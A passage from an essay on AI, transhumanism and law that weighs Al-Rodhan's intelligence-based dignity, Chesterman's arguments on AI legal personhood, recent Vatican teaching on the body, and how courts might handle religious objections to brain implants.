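Al-Rodhan's most important proposal is to base dignity on intelligence and agency, not on biology alone. A machine could then deserve respect, but the change would also be risky for humans. A newborn baby has less intelligence and agency than many pets, and human-rights law protects her because she is human. If dignity were proportional to intelligence, people who had merged with machines could claim more of it than others. Al-Rodhan doesn't propose that, and he worries that giving machines full moral status could weaken human dignity, but he doesn't explain how his principle would prevent this.

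Including the singularity makes an analysis less specific. In the essay, Al-Rodhan can discuss the fate of civilisation, but he can't identify a victim, a violated right or an official who must act. Few people would disagree with his call for ethical design and international cooperation, but a government would struggle to turn it into law.

In *From Slaves to Synths*, a chapter for a book on law after the singularity, the legal scholar Chesterman (2026) asks whether AI should become a legal person. Legislators may create a legal person for practical reasons, as they do with companies, or recognise one because it has moral worth. Chesterman concludes that neither reason is yet strong enough to make AI a legal person.

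Granting an AI legal personhood for practical reasons could even harm victims. If the AI had no money, its developer might still tell an injured patient to sue it. Gebru and colleagues had warned against this kind of confusion between a machine and its makers. The moral reason for granting personhood would be far stronger for an upload, if the upload were conscious.

### The Vatican and the body

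Religious authorities can discuss merging with machines before anyone is harmed or a product exists, because they advise people on how to live as well as on what states owe them. The Vatican's *Quo vadis, humanitas* (2026), which a theological commission published in March, devotes part of a chapter to transhumanism and posthumanism. There the commission discusses how people shape their identity "starting from the body given" to them. Moravec, by contrast, started from the mind's pattern and called everything else "mere jelly".

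Pope Leo XIV followed with an encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, about protecting the human person in the time of AI. He signed the *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) on 15 May, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*. That encyclical was about the rights and duties of workers and employers during industrialisation, so the date links AI to a practical tradition of Catholic teaching.

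Religious objections to implants could also give courts concrete cases to decide. An employer might want its programmers to have brain implants, and one might refuse because she believes she must not alter the body God gave her. In *Eweida and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights found in favour of an airline employee whose company had stopped her from wearing a visible cross. In the same judgment, it ruled against a nurse whose hospital had asked her to remove hers because it feared that a patient might pull on the chain or that the cross might touch an open wound.

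The programmer would have a stronger claim than either woman in one way, because her employer would be asking her to have surgery rather than take off a necklace. Her employer would probably reply that she could no longer do the job without an implant. A court could weigh those arguments without deciding whether the singularity was near.
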